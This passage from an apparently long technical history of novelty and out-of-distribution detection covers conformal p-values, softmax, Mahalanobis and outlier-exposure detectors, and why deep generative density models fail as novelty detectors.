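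Fang and colleagues also found that, for fully connected neural networks, the problem without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it offers little practical reassurance, because a detector that memorises its training inputs and flags everything else would also succeed once it had seen nearly all the normal inputs that can occur.

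They also studied collections with a limited number of normal distributions. When inputs have a limited range, the problem is learnable exactly when each normal distribution has a single detector that is nearly the best possible against every novel distribution that might accompany it. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

These theorems do not show that existing detectors fail on any particular task. In the theorems, an opponent chooses the distributions after seeing the algorithm, whereas nothing makes a cracked bearing's readings fall in the one tiny gap that the detector overlooked. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties, and propose studying average cases instead. But an engineer who wants a guarantee has to justify an assumption, such as the width of the gap, that normal data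 cannot confirm.

### Conformal p-values

Controlling false alarms requires much weaker assumptions. An engineer can hold out n normal readings, calculate their novelty scores and compare each new score with them. The conformal p-value of a new reading is

(1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

With 99 held-out readings, a new reading that scores higher than all but two of them has a p-value of (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. A detector with a cutoff of p ≤ 0.05 flags the new reading if its score is among the five highest of the 100.

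If the new reading is normal and exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This holds for any score and any distribution, so the engineer does not need an accurate density model or an assumption about the distribution's tails.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out readings, a particular detector's rate will lie between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. The smallest possible p-value with n held-out readings is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one false alarm per million normal readings requires almost a million held-out readings. Extreme value theory can reach such rates with less data, but only by extrapolating.

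An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) illustrates this with invented scores for networks that draw a box around each object in an image. Normal objects score around 10 in small boxes and around 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and novel objects score 2 higher in each group. With equal numbers of each size, a single threshold that flags 5% of normal objects flags about 10% of those in small boxes and none in large ones. It also misses every novel object in a large box.

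Ranking each box only against held-out boxes of the same size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92. It also limits the false-alarm rate in each size group, provided the boxes within the group are exchangeable. Lee and colleagues note that exchangeability may fail if the held-out boxes come from images used to train the network, and that objects in the same image depend on each other. Similarly, when a machine wears with age, its later readings are not exchangeable with those from its first month.

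A valid p-value does not guarantee that a detector does better than chance. A detector that ignored the reading and used a random number as its score would have a false-alarm rate and a detection rate of 5% each.

More sensible scores can also fail. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues. If a score gives some different normal inputs the same value, there is a novel distribution whose scores are distributed exactly like those of normal inputs. On that novel distribution, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

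Suppose normal readings are Gaussian with a mean of 0, and the score is the distance from 0. If a fault makes every negative reading positive without changing its size, the distribution of scores stays the same, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag only 5% of the faulty readings. Looking at ten successive readings together would help, because ten independent normal readings would all be positive only about one time in a thousand.

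## Deep classifiers and the new name "out-of-distribution detection", 2015–2026

In the 2010s, deep neural networks, which have many hidden layers, became the standard tool for classifying images. They still divided all the probability among a fixed list of classes, so an unfamiliar image could get a confident label. Researchers documented this problem in the mid-2010s, and by 2017 they had a new name for the task of detecting such images, "out-of-distribution detection", along with a simple score and a set of public tests.

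### Confident labels for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people could not recognise but that a network would label with near certainty. They tested one network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and another that sorted photographs into a thousand classes after training on 1.3 million images from ImageNet.

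The search started with random pixels. In each round it changed some of them at random and kept the new image if the network's confidence in any class had risen. In fewer than 50 rounds it produced, for every digit from 0 to 9, an image of static that the digit reader labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence across the thousand classes was about 22%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. When the search built images from regular shapes instead of independent pixels, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

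Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the region a classifier assigns to a class is much larger than the area its training examples occupy, as Vasconcelos had found with two clusters of points. They suggested that a model of p(x) could help, because a user could discount the network's confidence where p(x) was low. Bishop had proposed the same check twenty years earlier. But the density models of 2014 could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

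They also tried retraining the networks with the meaningless images as an extra class. This failed for the digit reader. After 15 rounds, such images made up a quarter of its training set, but the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet network, a single round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had made those pictures with the same kind of image generator, so the network had learned to recognise the generator's style, and perhaps also the lack of a real object.

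To measure how often a network is overconfident about the unfamiliar images it happens to receive, researchers need a sample of novel images that were not chosen for their effect on the network. A search for the worst possible images cannot provide such a sample.

### The 2017 baseline

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), presented at a conference in 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on one collection and used that collection's test images as the normal inputs. For novel inputs, they used images from a different collection or random noise. They scored each input by its maximum softmax probability, the largest of the network's class probabilities. The lower the score, the more likely they considered the input to be novel.

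| Training data | Novel inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
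| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |

The digit classifier's average confidence on noise was 91%, which is too high if read as the probability that its answer is correct. But the AUROC can still be high, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If most real digits score above 99%, a threshold at 99% would flag noise that scores 91%.

They ran similar tests on text and speech. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative gave an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting product reviews. A speech recogniser gave at least 0.98 for detecting speech mixed with any of eight kinds of background noise. The results were much worse for some novel inputs that closely resembled the training data. A network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text gave an AUROC of 0.80 for tweets and only 0.61 for weblogs.

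The same score also separated the network's correct answers from its mistakes on normal images, with an AUROC of 0.97 for MNIST, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. Chow designed his reject rule for this task, and it used the same quantity, which he called m. But his proof covered only inputs from the known classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel had no proof for other inputs, and a general one is impossible, as the bearing reading of 20 shows.

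The baseline's success is therefore a finding about particular networks and data. In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed an explanation, the familiarity hypothesis. A network trained on photographs learns features that respond to parts of known objects, and an unfamiliar image may strongly activate only a few of them. The network's outputs are then small and similar, so the largest probability is low. If they are right, the score detects the absence of familiar features and can miss a novel object that has some of them.

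Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that other methods could beat their baseline. They attached a decoder that reconstructs the input, much as Pomerleau had done in 1992, and trained another component to tell clean examples from distorted ones. In a set of speech tests, this raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97, even though the distortions in training differed from those in the tests.

### Making the largest probability more useful

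*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a modified score called ODIN. In one comparison, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the baseline missed 34.7% of the novel images and ODIN missed 4.3%.

ODIN divides the network's outputs by a constant T, which can be as large as 1,000, before applying the softmax function. For a large T, the largest probability among k classes is approximately

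1/k + (largest output − average output) / (kT),

so the ranking depends on how far the largest output stands above the average. Suppose a network with four classes gives one image outputs of 10, 9, 0 and 0, and another image outputs of 3, 0, 0 and 0. The first image strongly resembles two classes, while the second weakly resembles one. The ordinary largest probability is 0.73 for the first and 0.87 for the second, so the baseline treats the first as more novel. The gaps above the average are 5.25 and 2.25, so with a large T the second image looks more novel. Dividing by T thus goes some way towards separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which Chow's rule cannot do.

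ODIN also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the largest probability. This usually raises that probability more for normal images than for novel ones, which widens the gap between them. The user has to choose the size of the shift and the value of T. The researchers chose both using novel images, which are seldom available in practice.

### Distances between learned features

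Other detectors ignore the class probabilities and examine the features, which are the values in a network's hidden layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the mean μ_c of the training features for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together. Their novelty score for an input x with features f(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

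min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Statisticians had used this distance for decades, including in Hotelling's T², and the only new part of the formula was f. An inspector using T² chose a few measurements by hand, whereas the network learns hundreds of features from the training images. The learned features make it possible to apply the distance to photographs, where individual pixels mean very little.

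Lee and colleagues justified the score by noting that if each class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the posterior probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They inferred that the features of such a classifier might be Gaussian, but very different densities can lead to the same posterior. They also found that choosing the nearest class mean was as accurate as using the network's own outputs. This result also tests the boundaries between the classes and provides little evidence about the density far from them. The score therefore has to be justified by how well it detects novel images.

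In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers as novel inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the baseline detected 32.5% of them, the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5% and ODIN 86.6%. Lee and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96.4% by shifting the pixels, as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers. They tuned these additions on 1,000 images from each collection, including the novel one. They then repeated the tuning without novel images, using normal images altered to mislead the network.

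| Training data | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on novel images | ODIN, tuned without them | Mahalanobis, tuned on novel images | Mahalanobis, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |

These are detection rates for house numbers at the same false-alarm rate. The Mahalanobis method still came first, but on CIFAR-100 its detection rate fell by more than half. The drop was small for most of the other pairs of collections tested. An engineer cannot know in advance which kind of pair a new application will resemble, so the figures from tuning without novel images are the better guide to performance in use.

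In 2025 Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein proposed a variant called Mahalanobis++, which rescales each feature vector to a length of 1 before measuring distances. Two images of the same class can have feature vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), which both become (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling. Müller and Hein found that this variation in length made the features fit the Gaussian model badly, and reported that removing it improved detection across many networks.

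Yiyou Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption in 2022. They scored an image by the distance from its rescaled features to the k-th nearest features in the training set. This gives the same ranking as Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry's 1965 density estimate applied to learned features, and it has the same drawback that the training data must be stored.

A classifier learns only what helps it separate its training classes, and distances between its features cannot reveal differences that the network has discarded.

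### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on examples that they should not classify, as Bromley and Denker had done with rubbish images. For each training image x and outlier x′, the training loss is

−ln P(correct class | x) + λ × (−1/k) Σ ln P(c | x′),

where the sum runs over all k classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes it is then 2.30, whereas an output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network towards having no preference among the classes when it sees an outlier.

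Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers for the networks trained on CIFAR and on house numbers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. They removed any images that also appeared in CIFAR. For larger photographs, they used ImageNet classes outside the usual thousand. They tested the networks on collections kept out of training.

| Training data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
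|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |

The false-alarm rates are measured with the detector set to catch 95% of the novel images. The score is the largest class probability both before and after the additional training, so the whole gain comes from that training.

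That gain is far larger than the one Vasconcelos got from random patterns, and the experiments suggest that using real, varied images made the difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise and detected new kinds of input no better than before. Artificial images from a second network, trained to produce examples near the class boundaries, raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real images raised it to 0.972. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. Outliers from 30 classes worked clearly better than outliers from 10, but going beyond 50 classes added almost nothing, and 50,000 images worked nearly as well as the full collection.

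The designers of early digit readers had no such supply of real images. But a collection gathered from the web probably contains pictures similar to many of the test images, even if none are the same, so the results may be better than an engineer could expect for a truly unforeseen input. In one test, however, a network trained on house numbers, with ordinary photographs as its outliers, became much better at detecting emojis, which suggests that this similarity isn't the full explanation. The network's false-alarm rate when catching 95% of the emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

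### Harder benchmarks

Early tests often paired image collections that differed in many ways. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in colour, sharpness and layout, so a detector can separate them by these features without recognising a new kind of object. Later benchmarks distinguish semantic shift, which introduces new classes, from covariate shift, which changes the appearance of familiar ones, for example from handwritten digits to typed ones. William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD in 2024 to test semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible.

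Detection is much less reliable under these conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on the thousand ImageNet classes. They used four scores calculated from the networks' outputs, including the largest probability, and set the threshold to flag 5% of normal images. On average, the detectors missed over 60% of the novel images. Li and colleagues also think the 2017 baseline is still highly competitive with later scores on the more demanding benchmarks.

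Readers comparing published results need to check which inputs a paper calls "positive". Li and colleagues' "false positive rate" is the share of novel images the detector accepts, but the outlier exposure paper uses almost the same name for the share of normal images it flags.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because training a classifier only on known classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. A score based on the classifier's outputs measures how uncertain it is about which known label applies. A score based on its features measures how far an input is from the training data, but the classifier learned those features to tell the known classes apart. Neither score is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

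In one demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Traits such as fur and ears separate cats from vehicles, but dogs have them too, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To measure how common such overlap is, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and novel images. This "oracle" uses examples that a real detector would not have, and they treat its remaining error as error that no feature-based method can remove. That error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from across the internet.

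Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle because they had no information about which features mattered. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given novel collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wildlife. An engineer would therefore have to know what the novel inputs look like before choosing the features.

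Scores based on the networks' outputs failed on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, as one would expect from the older distinction between the two. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network is uncertain about them even though they are familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. The networks were also as certain about pictures of striped textures as about normal images, so detection of the textures was close to random.

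The usual remedies did not remove these failures. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the largest-probability score helped for some networks and datasets but not for others. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Li and colleagues also trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice. Tax's warning about an "other" class for fruit applies here almost unchanged.

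Weight uncertainty is a flawed signal of novelty because it shrinks as a Bayesian network gets more training data from the known classes, even though novel objects remain just as common. In a test with three classes, detection became worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

### How far the critique reaches

A detector could have a lower error than the oracle. The oracle uses one flat boundary through the features of the last hidden layer, and a curved boundary, such as those of the Mahalanobis score, might separate images that a flat one cannot. Earlier layers may also retain information that the last one has lost, and Lee and colleagues often got better detection from them. So "irreducible" is too strong for that 5%, although the dogs and cats show that overlap can be nearly complete in a small network.

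A network with three classes is also an extreme case. An ImageNet classifier has to separate more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it must learn many details that could help reveal an unknown breed. Li and colleagues agree that training on more data and more classes generally improves detection, but their results show that the improvement is slow on ImageNet-OOD and is not guaranteed.

The best reply is that an operator usually wants to know whether the network's answer is wrong, and uncertainty about the label is directly relevant to that. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting mistakes and detecting novel inputs as related problems, and their score was useful for both. Flagging a familiar but ambiguous photograph is still useful, because a person then checks a case that the network might well have got wrong. The reply does not help when a network that has no label for dogs confidently calls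 a dog a cat, because the score does not reveal the error.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, as they note, this depends on the ratio between the density of novel inputs and the density of normal ones. It is the ratio in Bishop's rule, and nobody knows its numerator. Outlier exposure in effect replaces Bishop's constant density with a collection of web images. The critique identifies what the popular scores leave out, but a method that included it would still need an assumption of this kind. (Models that estimate the density of normal images have further difficulties.)

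### Six names for overlapping problems

The vocabulary changed along with the methods. Statisticians wrote of "outlying observations" well before Grubbs's 1950 paper, and "outliers" was the standard word by the time of Barnett and Lewis's 1978 textbook. "Novelty" entered the neural network literature with Kohonen and Oja's novelty filter in 1976, and Bishop used "novelty detection" in a title in 1994. In 1993, Smyth used "anomaly detection" for his antenna monitor, and Mary Moya and colleagues described "one-class classifier" networks for recognising targets. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined "open set recognition" in 2013, for systems that must classify known classes and reject unknown ones. Researchers on face and speaker recognition had used "open set" earlier.

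*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), co-authored by Hendrycks, credits the 2017 baseline with coining "out-of-distribution detection". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had already used "out-of-distribution examples" in the title of a 2011 paper, where the phrase meant extra training data that improved a network rather than inputs that a detector should flag.

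The new name came with a slightly different definition. For Bishop, an input was novel if the density of the training data was low there. In most OOD benchmarks, an input is novel if it comes from a different dataset than the training data. The definitions differ on rare normal inputs, such as a photograph of a cat in a bath, which has a low density but belongs to the training distribution. A density check is supposed to flag that photograph, but an OOD benchmark counts flagging it as an error. The definitions also differ on a typical photograph of a cat that happens to be in the other dataset, which is novel only by the benchmark's definition.

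According to the survey, earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often used low-quality data or data that other researchers could not obtain. Repurposing well-known public datasets made results easy to compare. That probably contributed as much to the spread of the new name as the score itself, which takes one line of code.

### What the reference lists show

When methods from different decades resemble each other, the later researchers may have learned from the earlier ones or arrived at the same idea independently. Citations can help show which happened. Besides Bishop's and Chow's papers, the obvious works to look for in the later papers' reference lists are two reviews of novelty detection, by Markos Markou and Sameer Singh (2003) and by Marco Pimentel and colleagues (2014).

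None of these works is among the roughly forty that Hendrycks and Gimpel cite, in the main reference list of Nguyen and colleagues, or in the reference list of the outlier exposure paper. Lee and colleagues cite Bishop only as a co-author of a 2006 paper on combining generative and discriminative models, which they mention as an example of semi-supervised learning. Li and colleagues, who arrived at the ratio in Bishop's rule, do not cite him.

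The links among the deep learning papers are easy to document. ODIN starts from the 2017 baseline and modifies its score. Lee and colleagues compare their method with both and mention a 2017 detector that applied kernel density estimates to features. Hendrycks and colleagues build outlier exposure on the baseline and take the penalty for confident predictions on outliers from a paper that used artificial images.

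These papers have a few links to older work. The Mahalanobis score is named after the older distance measure it uses, and Lee and colleagues cite a 2012 textbook for its statistical model. In a footnote about the entropy of the outputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel cite a 1997 paper by Gethin Williams and Steve Renals on confidence measures for speech recognisers with neural networks. The outlier exposure paper cites Peter Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp's 2008 work on classifiers with a reject option, which uses Chow's model of a fixed penalty for declining to answer. This connects the paper indirectly to Chow, but Hendrycks and colleagues mention the reject option only as an alternative that performed less well in their tests.

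The reference lists give no evidence that the newer methods were derived from the earlier work they most resemble. The outlier exposure paper does not cite Bromley and Denker's rubbish training, and the baseline paper does not cite Pomerleau's reconstruction method. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted pixels to increase a network's confidence in a class, as Linden and Kindermann had done in 1989, but they credit the procedure to papers from 2009 and later.

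Someone who learned the subject from these papers would have found little in them that led back to the 1990s, and a search for "out-of-distribution" would not have matched the title of Bishop's paper. The researchers may still have known about the earlier work, or learned its ideas from textbooks and colleagues. Conference papers have limited space, and researchers tend to cite the methods they compare against.

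### The training distribution of a web-scale model

An engineer who trains a detector on vibration readings can say exactly which readings it was trained on. It is much harder to say what was in the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web, and "training distribution" can then mean more than one thing.

DINOv2 illustrates the difficulty. Li and colleagues treated the thousand ordinary ImageNet classes as in-distribution and ImageNet-OOD as novel. But DINOv2's training data included the larger ImageNet collection, which is also the source of the images in ImageNet-OOD, so the network had probably been trained on many of the "novel" images. They were novel only relative to the labels that the researchers later chose, and a perfect estimate of the density of the network's training data would not have flagged them.

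With language models, it may not be clear that a detector should raise an alarm. Li and colleagues used BART, a network trained first on a large body of general text and then on sentence pairs from Multi-NLI. It had to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used a similar collection, SNLI, as the novel data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, the detectors missed over 95% of SNLI pairs, which is no better than chance. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so if BART labels its pairs correctly, flagging them would only create work. Li and colleagues themselves argue that a model should often adapt to a mild change in its inputs instead of raising an alarm.

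Almost any ordinary sentence or photograph resembles something in the training data of a model trained on the web, so this resemblance is weak evidence that the model's answer is reliable. The web may contain only a few examples relevant to a rare question, and some of them may be wrong. An engineer can still define familiarity relative to the inputs on which someone has tested the model, and apply any of the scores above to that smaller set. If a hospital has tested a web-trained model only on scans from one machine, scans from another machine are novel for the hospital's purposes, even if the model saw thousands like them in training.

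## Why better density models failed as novelty detectors, 2018–2026

Bishop's novelty check needs an estimate of the input density p(x), and for two decades nobody had a good one for photographs. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. By 2018, deep generative models, neural networks trained to describe the distribution of their inputs, could estimate such densities and generate new images from them. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these density estimates could be used to detect novel images, as Bishop had proposed. They found that the models often assigned higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, the opposite of what they expected.

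### How the models calculate a density

Most of their tests used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers, z, which should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for stretching. For example, if f doubles a single variable x, z is spread over twice the range, so the density at x is twice the density at the corresponding z. They also tested PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder, which represents each image as a compressed code.

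They reported densities in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A compression program based on the model would need roughly this many bits per value, compared with 8 for an uncompressed image. A lower figure means a higher density.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
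| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | New house numbers | 2.057 |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave images of house numbers a higher density than its training photographs. The average log density of the house numbers was 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of new CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 3,300 bits per image. Their geometric mean density was therefore about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher.

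The same thing happened when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces and tested it on house numbers. A model trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to house numbers than to ImageNet images, and did the same by a smaller margin for both CIFAR collections. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder also gave higher densities to digits than to clothing, and to house numbers than to CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the problem was present throughout training.

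*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.064. Flagging high densities instead of low ones would raise this to 0.936. But the reversed rule would fail for a model trained on house numbers, because such a model gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. To choose the right rule, an engineer would have to know in advance which kind of novelty to expect.

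### Novel inputs that vary less than normal ones

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, because it accounted for the higher density of house numbers in their model. However, a version of Glow that stretches every image by the same amount also gave house numbers a higher density. They then approximated the difference in average log density for that version and found that it depended mainly on how much the pixel values vary. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance in all three colours. They concluded that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Moving the pixels of either collection towards grey, which reduces the variance, raised the density as they had predicted.

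The approximation is crude, but a simple case shows that the effect can occur even with a perfect model of p(x). Suppose normal readings are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and novel readings have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The novel readings are usually closer to the mean, where p(x) is highest, so the model usually gives them a higher density than normal readings. The AUROC is 0.30 with one such variable, 0.02 with ten independent ones and practically zero with 3,072.

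Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem gave the general relationship in 2022. For a perfect density model, the average log density of normal inputs minus that of novel inputs is

KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

H is the entropy, the average of minus the log density, and is larger for more varied data. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(x)/p(x) over novel inputs, and measures how far the novel distribution is from the normal one. In the example, the divergence is 0.318 per variable and the entropy of the novel readings is 0.693 lower, so the result is −0.375. Novel inputs have a higher average log density than normal ones whenever their entropy is lower by more than the divergence.

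### Typical sets

A point can have high density even though samples almost never fall near it. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 variables, the density is highest at the origin, yet almost all samples lie between 53 and 58 units away. The density falls with distance r as e^(−r²/2), but the volume at that distance grows as r³⁰⁷¹, and the product peaks near √3,072, or about 55. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at an ordinary sample, so no useful density threshold would flag the origin as novel.

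Distances to the training data would not help here either. The origin is about 55 units from every training sample, while two independent samples are about 78 units apart. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training sample would give the origin a lower novelty score than a new normal input.

The typical set is the region where samples nearly always fall. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed checking whether inputs belong to it. They compared the average of −log p(x) over a batch of test images with the same average over the training images, and flagged the batch if the difference was too large in either direction. They set the limit by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out normal images.

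For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. For Glow trained on clothing images, it flagged 14% of batches of two images of digits and every batch of ten. But an operator who must judge images one at a time cannot use batches, and in a mixed batch, unusually high densities could cancel unusually low ones.

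The test also fails when novel data and training data have similar densities. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on faces, the log densities of CIFAR photographs peaked at almost the same value as those of faces, so the test could not separate them. The result also depended on the model. With models trained on clothing, the test flagged 99% of two-image batches of letters from NotMNIST when it used the variational autoencoder, but only 1% when it used PixelCNN.

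### Would a perfect model make the same mistake?

The typical-set explanation assumes that relevant novel inputs can lie where the true density of normal inputs is high. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath examined this assumption in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) and instead attributed the failure to errors in the models' density estimates.

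The disagreement is partly about whether normal and novel images overlap. If a house number could never occur among CIFAR-10 images, its true density would be zero, and a perfect model would flag it. The divergence in the formula above would then be infinite, so no difference in entropy could outweigh it. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) object that even slight Gaussian noise in the photographs would make the density positive everywhere.

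A positive density can still be extremely low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a house number differs from the closest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by ten levels at every value. The density at the house number is then over 200,000 bits lower than at that photograph, a gap far larger than the 3,300-bit advantage that Glow gave house numbers. Estimation error is therefore a plausible explanation for these two collections. It cannot explain every case, because the test also failed in the Gaussian example, where the model was perfect.

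*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised form of the typical-set test worked well on the earlier problems, so a failed density threshold is not conclusive evidence that the model is wrong.

If the models are wrong about house numbers, ordinary training does little to correct them, because it rewards high density only on the training images. Nalisnick and colleagues never saw Glow generate anything like a house number after training on CIFAR-10, so the total probability it assigns to such images must be very small, however high the density at each one. Moving all of that probability to CIFAR-10 photographs would barely change the training score. Bishop had pointed out that training does not constrain a classifier where inputs are rare, and this also applies to the density model used to check the classifier.

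### Any density can be made flat

Even a perfect density depends on how the engineer measures the input. Bishop's threshold already had this problem when pressure readings were replaced by their logarithms, and Le Lan and Dinh showed that it extends to invertible changes of variables in general. Any such change lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it brings them together, according to the same formula that flows use.

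For the machine that idles with readings around 0 and runs with readings around 10, the engineer could replace each reading with the share of normal readings below it. A reading of 0 becomes about 0.25 and a reading of 5 becomes 0.5. Only about 0.003% of normal readings lie between 4 and 6, so that interval shrinks to a width of about 0.00003. On the new scale, normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their density is 1 everywhere in that range. The change loses no information, but a density threshold can no longer separate the abnormal reading of 5 from the normal reading of 0. The typical-set test fails too, because every log density equals the average.

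A similar construction works with many variables, and Le Lan and Dinh proved that other changes of variables can give the points almost any ranking by density. The ranking can still change even if the new variables must follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. With two or more variables, some transformation always leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen novel one. It makes the distribution uniform, rotates a small region so that the two points change places, and then reverses the first step. A flow's Gaussian output therefore does not guarantee that novel images will land in the Gaussian's tails.

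Their argument means that a density threshold includes an assumption about the scale, which the engineer has to justify. It does not prove that density must fail on any particular scale, and nobody chose pixels to mislead a detector. Digital images have a finite number of possible values, and renaming those values does not change their probabilities. But the probabilities depend on how the camera or software divides brightness and colour into levels.

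The ratio q(x)/p(x) does not depend on the scale. Le Lan and Dinh also consider it more transparent than a density threshold, because the engineer has to say where novelties are likely to be.

### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

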